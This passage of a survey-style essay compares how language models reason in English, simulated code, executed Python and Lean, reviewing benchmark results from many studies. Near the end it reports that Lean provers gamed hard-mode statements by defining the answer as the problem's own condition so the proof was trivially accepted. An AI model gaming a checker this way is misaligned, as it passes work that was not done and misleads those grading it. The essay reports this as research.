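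A more awkward doubt is whether the models used their programs at all on the simulation route. Nothing forces a model that has written a function to follow it, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it may answer partly from the question. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models simulating code sometimes relied on memory or on what it calls "lazy" pattern recognition instead of going step by step. If that happened here, the simulation route was partly English reasoning with an unused program attached, and the two routes would score alike even if following code carefully were better or worse. Changing one line of the program and seeing whether the answer changes with it would be a way to find out. (An interpreter doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), which trains a model to reason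 in code, reports that many tool-using models reach a large share of their final answers through English.)

The experiment's tasks are algorithmic problems with fixed answers, stated precisely enough to program, so the results have little bearing on proofs, open-ended questions or problems where the hard part is working out what the question means.

### Rewriting the question as code

Two older studies found that notation alone can help, at least on some tasks. In the first, Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, had a model translate a question and its background document into simplified Python. A rule about a housing grant, for instance, might become:

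```python
# You can get the grant if you live alone and rent your home.
if lives_alone and rents_home:
    can_get_grant = True
```

The code keeps the original sentences as comments, and nothing runs it. The same model then reads the code, reasons step by step and answers. In the comparison condition, the model reads the original text instead.

GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets that require applying rules to a case. ConditionalQA covers public policies such as benefits, ShARC covers government rules, and BoardgameQA uses made-up game rules that can conflict, in versions that need one, two or three steps of inference. Code prompts scored higher than text prompts in 11 of the 15 comparisons, by an average of 8.5 points on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Text prompts scored higher in the other four, by an average of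 4.2 points. GPT-3.5 had the largest gain from code, rising from 27.8 to 50.3 on three-step BoardgameQA, but it scored 8 points lower with code on ShARC.

Puerto and colleagues then altered the code to find out why it helped. Using meaningless variable names lowered GPT-3.5's score by 1.6 to 6.6 points, and replacing the code with random code lowered it by 2.7 to 9.8. Removing the English comments lowered it by 5 to 17 points, so the code supplemented the English rather than replacing it.

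In the most relevant test, Puerto and colleagues translated the code back into English but kept its structure, stating every condition separately. GPT-3.5 did worse with this version than with code, and they concluded that code syntax itself helps. But on BoardgameQA the loss was only 1.4, 5.4 and 3.7 points for questions with one, two and three reasoning steps, while code had gained about 15, 22 and 16 points over ordinary text on the same development questions. So three-quarters or more of the gain remained in the English version, though this is a rough estimate because they ran the back-translation only once and scores varied a good deal between runs. Most of the benefit on these questions seems to come from sorting the text into explicit conditions, which English can also do. On ConditionalQA, however, the back-translated version did worse than even the original text.

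Code may also help a model keep track of facts. Puerto and colleagues interrupted GPT-3.5 after each reasoning step and asked about the facts in the problem. Even on questions it eventually answered correctly, it got 39% to 71% of these checks wrong with text prompts and 4% to 15% wrong with code prompts. But the researchers asked whether a stated fact was true in the text checks and asked for the value of a variable in the code checks, so some of the difference may come from the form of the question.

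Part of the gain came from fewer wrong "not enough information" answers. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral gave that answer too often when working from text, and Puerto and colleagues suspect that the explicit variables made the models more likely to give a definite answer. GPT-3.5's gap between text and code was also widest with one worked example for each type of answer, and it narrowed with more examples. This looks more like help in understanding the task than a new ability to reason.

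The effect of code prompts also depends on how the model was trained. Llama 2, trained mainly for text, did worse with code on all four datasets reported for it, and fell from 46 to 25 on ShARC. Code Llama, built for programming, improved on BoardgameQA but fell from 58 to 19 on ShARC, often because it printed a blank line instead of an answer. Liu, Yin and colleagues had reported in *The Magic of IF* that code models given code prompts were better at causal reasoning than text-only models. Because that comparison changes the model as well as the notation, Puerto and colleagues used models that handle both text and code.

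### What Chain of Code found without the interpreter

*Chain of Code* splits the work of running a program between an interpreter and a language model. Its main result was a score of 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 kinds of problem chosen because language models found them difficult. An English chain of thought scored 72%. The main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and each prompt contained three solved examples.

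The experiment also included versions with no interpreter, which are more informative about notation. The model scored 57% when it wrote code and then gave the final answer directly, and 63% when it also wrote out the values of the variables as it went, both well below the 72% for English. On average, this model reasoned worse by simulating code than by using English, but running the code with an interpreter raised its score above the one for English.

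The average combines very uneven results. Simulated code with written-out variables helped where a problem had many small facts to arrange and little to calculate. It beat English by 93% to 60% on Temporal Sequences, which asks when somebody could have gone somewhere given a timetable of the day, and by 79% to 66% on Logical Deduction, which asks for the order of objects from a set of clues. But it scored 0% on multi-step arithmetic, where English scored 48%, and 1% on completing sequences of brackets, where English scored 50%.

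Even these gains may come partly from the examples in the prompt, which showed the model how to structure a solution to that kind of problem. When three people independently wrote the code examples for Logical Deduction, the full method scored 64%, 54% or 43%, depending on whose examples it used. That 21-point spread is larger than the 13-point advantage over English. The 33-point gain on Temporal Sequences is harder to attribute to the examples, though *Chain of Code* did not repeat that task with examples written by other people.

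The table compares these results with those of the three-route experiment. The *Chain of Code* results are for the version in which Python must run the whole program, because in the full method the model helps run it.

| Setting | English | Code, simulated | Code, executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, six models | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Tong and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
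| *Chain of Code*, algorithmic tasks | 71% | 58% | 80% |
| *Chain of Code*, school word problems | 63% | 45% | 71% |
| *Chain of Code*, GPT-4 without examples, all tasks | 78% | 75% | 82% |

Simulated code never beats English by a meaningful margin in this table, and executed code always comes first. The Tower of Hanoi tests by Song and colleagues showed the same pattern more starkly, with English and simulated code each scoring zero out of five and executed code scoring five out of five. But these tasks favour execution. Python alone averaged 18% on the language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, such as judging whether a remark is sarcastic, compared with 74% for English, because it is hard to write programs for such tasks.

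### Python, R, C++ and JavaScript

The choice of programming language makes some difference even when an interpreter or compiler runs every program. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Python is Not Always the Best Choice*, compared Python, R, C++, Java and JavaScript on word problems, harder mathematics, dates, tables and the positions of objects. They left out C because they considered it too similar to C++. The prompts for all five languages used the same example questions and solution method, rewritten in each language's normal style. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and three code models, StarCoder, Code Llama and DeepSeek Coder.

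No language was best for every task and model. ChatGPT's average scores ranged from 69.1% in C++ to 71.0% in JavaScript, with Python at 70.7%. The differences between languages were larger on single tasks. On date questions, ChatGPT scored 46.6% in Python and 55.0% in both R and JavaScript, but R was its worst language for word problems and harder mathematics. The rankings also differed between models. C++ had the best average on DeepSeek Coder and the worst on the others.

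The date questions show how a difference between libraries can look like an advantage of one notation over another. One question gives the date as the last day of the first quarter of 2008 and asks for the date a year earlier. Python's standard tool for time differences has no unit for years, so the model's program subtracted 365 days. Because 2008 was a leap year, that gave 1 April 2007 instead of 31 March. R and JavaScript let a program change the year directly, and the model got the right answer in both. The reasoning was the same in all three languages, but a short, natural program for this question computes a different date in Python.

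Luo and colleagues found that a majority vote over five programs, each in a different language, did better than a vote over five Python programs. ChatGPT averaged 77.4% with the mixed languages and 72.8% with Python alone, and the advantage for the three code models was about three points. They attribute the difference to the fact that five Python attempts tend to repeat the same mistake, while programs in different languages fail in different ways. Having several notations therefore helps, but it requires running a program in each.

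### When English beats executed code

Executing code can also produce lower scores than reasoning in English. In *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?*, Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a majority vote over five attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, English reasoning scored 87.5% and executed Python 69.3%. On SVAMP, which is even simpler, the scores were 87.0% and 66.2%. On CollegeMath, a set of university-level textbook problems, Python scored higher, with 56.6% against 38.2% for English.

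Their explanation for the school problems is partly that the model sometimes didn't follow the instruction to write Python, made a syntax error or didn't print the result, and each counted as a wrong answer. With Python, the model also did better on the German version of SVAMP (73.9%) than on the English original, which is hard to explain by the mathematics. Writing a program therefore adds a step that can go wrong, with little benefit on problems where a model's arithmetic is already reliable. On harder problems, the calculation is more likely to fail than the program. The study had no simulation route, so it can't separate the effect of notation from that of execution.

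Xiong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *INC-Math*, tried combining English reasoning with executed code. They gave GPT-4o-mini the 1,342 hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. The model solved 50.6% with English alone and 36.6% with executed code alone. Writing an English solution before the program raised the score for code to 47.6%. Writing the program first and then reasoning in English about its output gave 50.9%, about the same as English alone.

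Compared with code alone, writing an English solution before the code fixed 243 answers and spoiled 102. Compared with English alone, adding code afterward fixed 158 and spoiled 189. Errors in the English carried over into the program, and the grading sometimes rejected a correct output for its format. Code-only solutions averaged 250 tokens, English alone 686, and English followed by code 856, so some of the apparent benefit of English may come from having more text to work in.

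### Does English reasoning help a model write code?

English may help with programming tasks as well as with mathematics problems solved in code. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on Python problems of varying difficulty and on one set of problems in 12 programming languages. A structured plan before the code raised the share of programs that passed every test at the first attempt by 5–12% on average. Simply adding "Let's think step by step" often made results worse.

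But GPT-5-Mini wrote the structured plans, and the model under test received them with the problem. The gain therefore combines the effect of planning in English with help from another, often stronger, model. The content of the plans mattered at least as much as their being in English. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them in a similar template, the results were 7.5% lower than with GPT-5-Mini's plans, and poor plans could produce worse results than no plan.

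*Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having each model do its own reasoning. It compared a plain request for code with one that began "Think step by step", using Qwen2.5-Coder base models, which are trained only to continue text, and versions further trained to follow instructions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the extra phrase raised the 1.5-billion-parameter base model's score by 13.4 points and lowered the instruction-following version's by 15.2. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the base models gained 16.5 and 28.7 points, while the instruction-following versions showed no significant effect.

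Part of the loss came from the 512-token limit. With the extra phrase, the small instruction-following model wrote longer answers, and the share it could not finish rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of the unfinished answers passed. But accuracy also fell among finished answers, from 66.7% to 52.3%, so the token limit was not the main cause. The base models may have gained for reasons unrelated to reasoning. At 1.5 billion parameters, the phrase made the base model's output shorter and more often complete, which suggests that the phrase worked as a cue to write a proper solution.

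### What could reconcile the findings

The studies that seem to disagree mostly rewrote different things. Puerto and colleagues rewrote the question and left the model to reason about it step by step, while Tong and colleagues rewrote only the solution. Prose can obscure the logical structure of a page of eligibility rules, and turning the rules into variables and conditions makes that structure explicit. A request to sort a list or find a shortest path is already explicit, so code has less to clarify.

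Algorithmic tasks and rule-based questions are also difficult for different reasons. On algorithmic tasks, models mostly fail at carrying out a long calculation, and writing it as a program doesn't shorten it if the model has to simulate the program. On rule-based questions, the calculation is trivial, and the main risk is that the model loses track of which conditions hold. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) describes a related division on visual puzzles, where English did better on puzzles that needed high-level concepts and programs did better on those that needed exact calculation.

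The age of the models could explain some of the remaining disagreement. The clearest gains from notation alone come from GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, with few examples in the prompt. A current reasoning model may break a question into its conditions without being asked for code, but these studies don't test that. A direct test would run the three routes on rule-based questions with a current model and add a fourth, a structured outline in English. If the outline did as well as the simulated code, the earlier gains would be due to the structure, whereas a better result from the code would mean that something about the notation itself helps.

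## Training experiments: models taught to reason in code

The prompting experiments used models without training them further. A model with little practice at using an interpreter may use it badly, so a fuller test also trains the model to reason in code. Most such studies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on competition problems with short answers.

### Two theorems about what an interpreter adds

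Lin and Xu begin with a limit on reinforcement learning that Wu and colleagues proved and called an "invisible leash". Reinforcement learning changes how likely a model is to write each of the texts it can already produce. If the starting model gives a solution a probability of exactly zero, it never writes that solution, so training can't reward it.

Lin and Xu's first theorem is that a tool can take a model past this limit. For some problems and some minimum probability ε, a model with a tool can write every solution it could write without the tool, and at least one more. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new question with a random string of m bits and repeats the same string if the question comes again. Suppose that solving a problem requires the oracle's answer. A model connected to the oracle gets the string with one call, while an unconnected model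 has to guess all m bits. If the connected model writes a certain solution with probability p, the unconnected one writes it with probability

q = p · 2⁻ᵐ.

With m = 256, q is below one in 10⁷⁷. If ε is between q and p, only the connected model can reach the solution. The connected model can also reason in text without the oracle, so Lin and Xu conclude that the connection doesn't reduce what it can solve.

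A random oracle is a poor stand-in for Python, though, because it holds information that the model lacks and could never work out. Python computes its outputs by fixed steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems imply that a suitable model with enough text could write those steps out. The proof therefore applies better to tools such as search engines than to running code. The claim that nothing is lost is also weaker than it sounds, because Lin and Xu show only that a model with tools can write every English solution with some probability, not that this probability is at least ε. A model that habitually calls Python will write its English solutions less often.

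Lin and Xu address the question of simulation with their second theorem, which shows that on large enough problems the program fits within the token budget but a written simulation of it doesn't.

This argument works only when the question is short and the computation is long, because the budget also counts the prompt. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which Python solves in one line. But unless the coefficients are stored in a file, the prompt has to contain a million of them, far too many for a budget of, say, 32,000 tokens, with or without Python. The theorem suits competition problems well because they rarely take more than a paragraph to state.

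### Up to 256 attempts with and without Python

To test the idea, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with a Python interpreter on 10,000 competition problems. They then gave it and a text-only model 256 attempts at each test problem, with at most 16,384 tokens per attempt. Two of the test sets were the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems each. The third, Omni-MATH-512, contains 512 problems from an olympiad collection, the hardest of those that a program can grade reliably.

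| Test | English, pass@1 | With Python, pass@1 | English, pass@256 | With Python, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On the AIME, the models differed mostly in how reliably they solved problems. After 256 attempts, the gap was only two problems in one year and three in the other. On Omni-MATH-512, the gap hardly narrowed with more attempts, going from 15.4 points to 13.7. The model with Python solved about as many of those problems in eight attempts as the English model did in 256. It solved 79 problems (15.4% of the benchmark) that the English model never solved, while the English model solved 9 (1.8%) that it never did. The English model would presumably solve some of the 79 with more attempts, since going from 128 to 256 still added 2.6 points.

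The pass@k comparison is flawed because its text-only model appears to have had neither Python nor the extra training. Lin and Xu label that model simply as Qwen3-8B, although they also trained an English-only copy on the same 10,000 problems and plot its progress during training. The difference in training probably matters more at pass@1 than at pass@256. Earlier work on English reasoning, which Lin and Xu cite, found that reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but often leaves a model solving fewer problems than its original version when both get many attempts.

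Lin and Xu also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the extent to which a standard algorithm would solve each Omni-MATH problem. Python helped most on problems with high ratings, but it still added about 9 points at pass@256 on those with the lowest ratings.

### How the model used Python

Lin and Xu describe three patterns. In the first, the model knows what to calculate and uses code for the tedious arithmetic. In the second, it turns an abstract problem into one that a program can solve by searching. In the third, it uses code to explore, testing guesses on small cases.

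For an example of search, take a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, inscribed in a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), each up to 100, can such a polygon exist? Writing x for a/(a + b), the model derived the condition

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

The model couldn't solve this algebraically, so it wrote a program that looked for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs, and the program returned 940. As Lin and Xu point out, this strategy would take far too many tokens in English, but the problem also has a short English solution. The left side tends to nπ/6 as x approaches 0 and to mπ/6 as x approaches 1. If one of m and n is below 6 and the other is above it, the left side must equal π for some x between 0 and 1. That gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs, and because the left side is a convex function of x, a little more work rules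 out the other pairs.

The example of exploration shows how training that rewards only correct answers can reinforce a bad proof. The problem asks for the largest λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, at least one of two related cubic equations has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model guessed √3 from a simple case, used Python to find the roots in several others, and then wrote a proof. The answer is right, but the proof wrongly claims that every non-real root of the first cubic, pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s, has |b|/|a| above √3. The cubic z³ + 12z² + 22z + 20 has that form, and its roots include −1 ± i, for which the ratio is 1.

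Lin and Xu then changed the training to favour early use of code. The first program appeared about 1,000 tokens into the response instead of about 4,000, and the average number of programs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Having Python available had helped, but using it earlier and more often did not detectably change accuracy on AIME 2025.

### THINC: one plan in English, then code

*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* gives code a much larger role. It argues that models that mix English and code often finish the derivation in English and run a program only to confirm it, or copy an arithmetic mistake from their English into the program as a hard-coded number. Under its method, THINC, the model may plan in English only at the start. It then writes only code blocks, each followed by the interpreter's output, until it gives the answer.

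One AIME 2026 problem asks how many whole numbers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for some distinct positive integers a and b. In its English plan, the model noted that a + b + ab = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 and decided to try all the pairs. Its first code block, simplified and with the variables renamed, was:

```python
found = set()
for small in range(1, 100):
    for large in range(small + 1, 100):
        value = small + large + small * large
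        if value > 100:
            break
        found.add(value)
print(len(found))
```

The interpreter returned 70. Four more blocks checked the result. One explained why the loop could safely stop early, another split the values into odd and even, a third counted again using the factors a + 1 and b + 1, and the last listed the values that never occur. (English is enough here too. The numbers that work are those for which n + 1 is composite but not the square of a prime. From 2 to 101 there are 74 composite numbers, four of which are squares of primes, which leaves 70.)

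To produce training examples, the researchers showed a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, three solutions in this format and had it solve further problems. They kept a solution only if its answer was right, all its code ran without errors, it had at least three code blocks and the plan took up less than half of the tokens. That left 12,200 examples. They then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to predict these solutions token by token.

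Reinforcement learning followed. The model tried each problem eight times, and every attempt received a score of

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over the eight attempts. If two of the eight are right, each of those scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. For this reason, the later stages of training left out problems that the model always solved.

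The tests were the AIME of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and BeyondAIME, a set of harder problems. Each model made 16 attempts per problem with up to 32,000 tokens. The most useful comparison for THINC is a model from *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) that mixes English and code freely and was trained from the same 4-billion-parameter starting point as THINC.

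| Model | How it reasons | Average over five contests |
|---|---|---|
| THINC-4B | English plan, then code | 78.1% ± 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | English | 75.2% ± 5.1 |
| ASTER-4B | English and code mixed | 73.8% ± 4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, THINC's starting model | English | 65.0% ± 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, THINC's teacher | THINC format, by prompting | 64.7% ± 4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Python, by prompting | 62.6% ± 5.6 |

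Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with access to Python than it did in English. Fine-tuning on the new format lowered its average further, to 48.1%. The gain came from reinforcement learning, which added about 30 points. The smaller model followed the same pattern and ended at 42.8%, compared with 32.2% for its starting model in English.

### What the THINC scores can support

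The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. If we treat the scores as independent, THINC-4B clearly improves on its starting model, with a lead of 13.1 ± 7.2 points. Its leads over the 235-billion-parameter model (2.9 ± 6.7) and ASTER-4B (4.3 ± 6.4) are smaller than their margins of error, so they don't establish a difference. Comparing the models problem by problem would probably be more precise, because they all faced the same questions.

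THINC-4B's clear gain over its starting model doesn't isolate the effect of code either, because THINC-4B also had 12,200 new examples and several hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and no English-only copy had the same extra training. More training in English can help a model this small. In the *ASTER* results, POLARIS-4B-Preview, an English-only model of the same size, scored 79.4% on AIME 2025 and 58.7% on HMMT, compared with 72.7% and 48.1% for THINC's starting model. THINC-4B scored higher, at 85.8% and 74.0%, but part of its improvement may have been possible without code.

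ASTER-4B is a closer but inexact match for THINC-4B. It learned from a different teacher, GPT-OSS-20B, and from about 4,000 examples instead of 12,200. Zhang and colleagues report that ASTER-4B, with a limit of 90,000 tokens, scores 90.0% on AIME 2025, 77.1% on HMMT and 61.7% on BeyondAIME, all higher than THINC-4B's scores with 32,000. The ranking may depend on the token limit, and THINC-4B might also improve with a higher one, so these scores don't show which format is better.

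The examples that taught the format all had positive whole numbers as answers, and so did many of the test problems. Such problems suit a program that searches through cases and prints one number. This can't fully explain THINC-4B's gains, because its largest gain over its starting model was on HMMT, where answers need not be whole numbers.

It is also debatable how far THINC-4B reasons in code. In the AIME 2026 example, the English plan contains the key insight, and English continues inside the programs as comments. The prompt for the teacher model asked for reasoning in that form. In the second code block, the argument that the loop can stop early is an English comment, which the interpreter ignores. The paper reports that 99.2% of THINC-4B's final answers appear in some interpreter output, but this would include cases where a program only printed an answer the model had already worked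 out.

Other studies found that English between programs is useful. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) concluded that models do better when they reason deliberately before calling a tool. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. They rewrote training examples to show more of these habits, which improved two models and made a third worse. THINC-4B does much of this checking in its code and comments, so the disagreement may be mainly about where a model should write its deliberation.

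### Comparisons with an English-only copy

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, came closer to the experiment that THINC lacks. They collected English solutions to mathematics problems and made a second version that replaced the hand calculations with Python programs and their outputs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the Python version, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They also put a second copy of the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in English alone. The table gives averages over 32 attempts per problem.

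| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | – |
| English, after both stages | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Python, after fine-tuning only | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Python, after both stages | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The copy with Python ended 27 points ahead on one test and 12.6 on the other, although it had 400 steps of reinforcement learning and the English copy had more than 1,000. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) skipped fine-tuning and started reinforcement learning from base models. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, 14 points higher than a model trained the same way without Python. At 1.5 billion parameters, the advantage was up to 12 points.

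These results show that a model can gain much more from training with an interpreter than from similar training in English. They don't show how much of the gain comes from writing code and how much from running it, because neither study trained a copy of the model to write programs and work out their output itself. In the three-route experiment, which used prompted models, execution accounted for nearly all the difference, and these results don't contradict that.

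However, the starting models in both studies were weak English reasoners by the standards of 2025, and the advantage shrinks or disappears with stronger ones. Feng and colleagues applied their method to a 32-billion-parameter model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's long English solutions. With Python, it scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 72.9% and 59.0% for the same starting model reasoning in English without tools.

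The paper's own method, CoRT, did better. It starts from 30 solutions in which people had inserted hints at the right places, such as a suggestion to let Python do a tedious calculation or a reminder not to recheck Python's arithmetic by hand. Over five sets of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 77.5% in English to 81.3% with Python. QwQ-32B, an English-only model of the same size, averaged 82.2%. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, two versions with Python averaged 58.3% and 56.4%, while DeepScaleR, which had reinforcement learning in English only, averaged 56.3%. These models had different training data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that thorough training in English can make up most of the difference on such problems.

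Python's more consistent advantage in this study was brevity. The hinted models used about 30% fewer tokens than the English models at 32 billion parameters and about 50% fewer at 1.5 billion. Li and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter version with only a general instruction to use Python. It used code mostly to check what it had already worked out in English, whereas the hinted version used about half of its code for new calculations. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 81.8% and 81.3%. This agrees with Lin and Xu's finding that how a model uses code matters less than one might expect.

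A study can overstate the benefit of training in code if it doesn't also train a copy of the model to reason only in English. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the *ReTool* method, and its average over three tests rose from 51.8% to 74.0%. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 43.8% to 67.5%. But Lin and Xu had measured the same model at 63.3% on that test, in English and before any extra training. Different test settings may explain some of the gap between the two starting scores, but measured against Lin and Xu's baseline, the gain would be about 4 points instead of 24.

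### English with more room

Reasoning in code used fewer tokens, which suggests that models reasoning in English may need more tokens rather than a different language. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) compared their own 7-billion-parameter model, trained to use Python, with two English reasoners of similar size on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of olympiad problems.

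| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to use Python | 34.4% | 1,726 |
| Qwen3-8B in English, at most 10,000 tokens | 33.0% | 9,705 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in English | 44.7% | 13,831 |

The distilled English model wrote eight times as much text as the model that used Python, and scored 10 points higher. The two were trained very differently, so the table doesn't show how much the extra text helped. Qwen3-8B used almost its whole text allowance on a typical problem, and must often have run out. This suggests that some failures of English reasoning on competition problems happen because the model reaches its limit before finishing.

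### Geometry, science and planning

Bai and colleagues also broke their results down by subject. Python brought substantial gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but very little in geometry, and training did not change that much. In their explanation, the difficulty in geometry lies in setting the figure up correctly, and running code doesn't help with that. (Coordinates turn some geometry into algebra, and one of Lin and Xu's examples does exactly that, but the model still has to choose them.)

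In their analysis of failed programs, 36% of the wrong solutions to AIME problems contained only code that ran without an error, while 39% of the right solutions contained at least one program that failed. An error message signals that something needs fixing, but when the wrong program runs without an error, the model can stop searching too early.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, THINC-4B averaged 66.5% and its starting model 66.3%. THINC-4B answered 91.4% of the questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 83.8% for the starting model. But the questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a model can raise that second figure just by varying its guesses.

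Results were better on planning and symbolic puzzles. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen and Liu, 2025) assembled 144 varied reasoning and planning tasks, held out 37 for testing, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to use Python on the rest. The model's average score on the test tasks rose from 44.1% to 72.4%. GPT-4o, without special training, scored 58.6% on the same tasks in text and 70.9% with a code interpreter. The GPT-4o comparison better isolates the effect of the tool, about 12 points, because the model is the same in both conditions.

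Newer models also benefit on tasks that require exact calculation, as GPT-5.4 did in the three-route experiment. The AIME can no longer show much difference for the strongest models, because scores are already near the maximum. In figures that Li, Tang and colleagues collected, OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored above 98% with tools on both the 2024 and 2025 contests.

### Taking the interpreter away

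If practice with code improves a model's reasoning in general, some of the benefit should remain when the interpreter is removed. Bai and colleagues tested this by running Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with Python, each time with and without the interpreter.

The trained model did much worse when it could not run its code. Bai and colleagues conclude that it had come to depend on execution and struggled to adapt. *ASTER* reports a similar result. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with up to 50 tool calls per problem scored 83.0% on AIME 2025 when allowed 256 calls, but 32.3% when allowed two. A copy trained with at most 10 calls scored 77.7% and 51.5% under the same two limits. The starting model, reasoning in English, had scored 72.7%. The 32.3% may understate what the trained model could do if it planned to reason in English from the start, because running out of calls halfway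 through a solution is a harsher test than never having them.

The four-way test also compared the trained and untrained models when both could use Python. The trained model did better on a single attempt, but over many attempts the untrained model solved the largest share of problems in any of the four conditions. Training had therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve with Python, without widening the range it could solve. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found something similar when it drew 16 answers per problem at different stages of training. Reinforcement learning mainly increased the number of problems on which nearly all the answers were right, both with and without a tool.

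These findings are evidence against the idea that learning to write Python gives a model a better way of thinking that it can use in English. However, they come from small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Pretraining includes far more code and could have different effects.

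## Experiments on proofs: Lean, English and both together

The contest problems in the training experiments had short final answers, which a program could grade without checking the reasoning. The answer to a proof problem is the reasoning itself, and a machine can check all of it only if it is written in a formal language. Lean should therefore help more with proofs than Python did on contests with numerical answers. But a Lean proof is also much harder to write than a ten-line Python program.

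### Over 80% in English, under 10% in Lean

*Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be a large advantage for English. On problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, a model that reasoned in English and checked its own work was right more than 80% of the time, while Lean provers succeeded less than 10% of the time. The problems come from PutnamBench, a set of 660 Putnam problems written as Lean statements, and were given in what Liu and colleagues call hard mode.

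Many competition problems ask for an answer, such as all the numbers x that satisfy some condition. The usual Lean version puts the known answer into the theorem, so the prover only has to confirm it. That is easy mode. In hard mode, the statement has two blanks. For the inequality x² − 3x + 2 < 0, it might look like this:

```lean
abbrev answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem solutions : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 - 3 * x + 2 < 0} = answer := by
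  sorry
```

The system has to replace the first `sorry` with the interval from 1 to 2, and the second with a proof. A model can exploit a loophole in this format by defining `answer` as "the set of x with x² − 3x + 2 < 0", which makes the theorem trivially true, so Lean accepts it. Liu and colleagues often found proofs that merely copied the problem's conditions, and had to remove them by hand.

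In their own system, GPT-OSS-120B, an open general-purpose model, solves the problem in English, looks for mistakes and corrects them for up to 30 rounds, then writes its answer into the Lean statement. Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs, then makes up to 32 attempts to prove that statement.

The English figure counts correct answers. GPT-OSS-120B found 293 of the 340 that PutnamBench asks for, or 86%, and nobody graded its arguments. The Lean figure counts complete proofs, which the system produced for 36 of the 660 problems, or 5.5%. The two figures therefore differ in task and model as well as language. Because a model can reach the right answer with a faulty argument or none, the 86% does not measure how often GPT-OSS-120B could write a correct proof in English.

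In easy mode, with every answer supplied, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 43 of the 660 problems. The total was only seven lower when the answers had to be found first, so the main obstacle was writing the proof in Lean.

The size of that obstacle depends on the prover. Liu and colleagues mention that Seed-Prover, a Lean system that revises its proofs using the compiler's error messages, had already proved more than half of PutnamBench. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 70.0%. The score of under 10% is one open prover's result with 32 attempts per problem, not a limit on what models can prove in Lean.

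A fairer comparison would ask for proofs in both languages. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this, MA-ProofBench, which covers mathematical analysis. Several models wrote many English proofs that graders judged fully correct, but proved almost none of the same theorems in Lean. The English scores are less certain than the Lean ones because graders can miss errors, but missed errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

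### Finding the answer in English first

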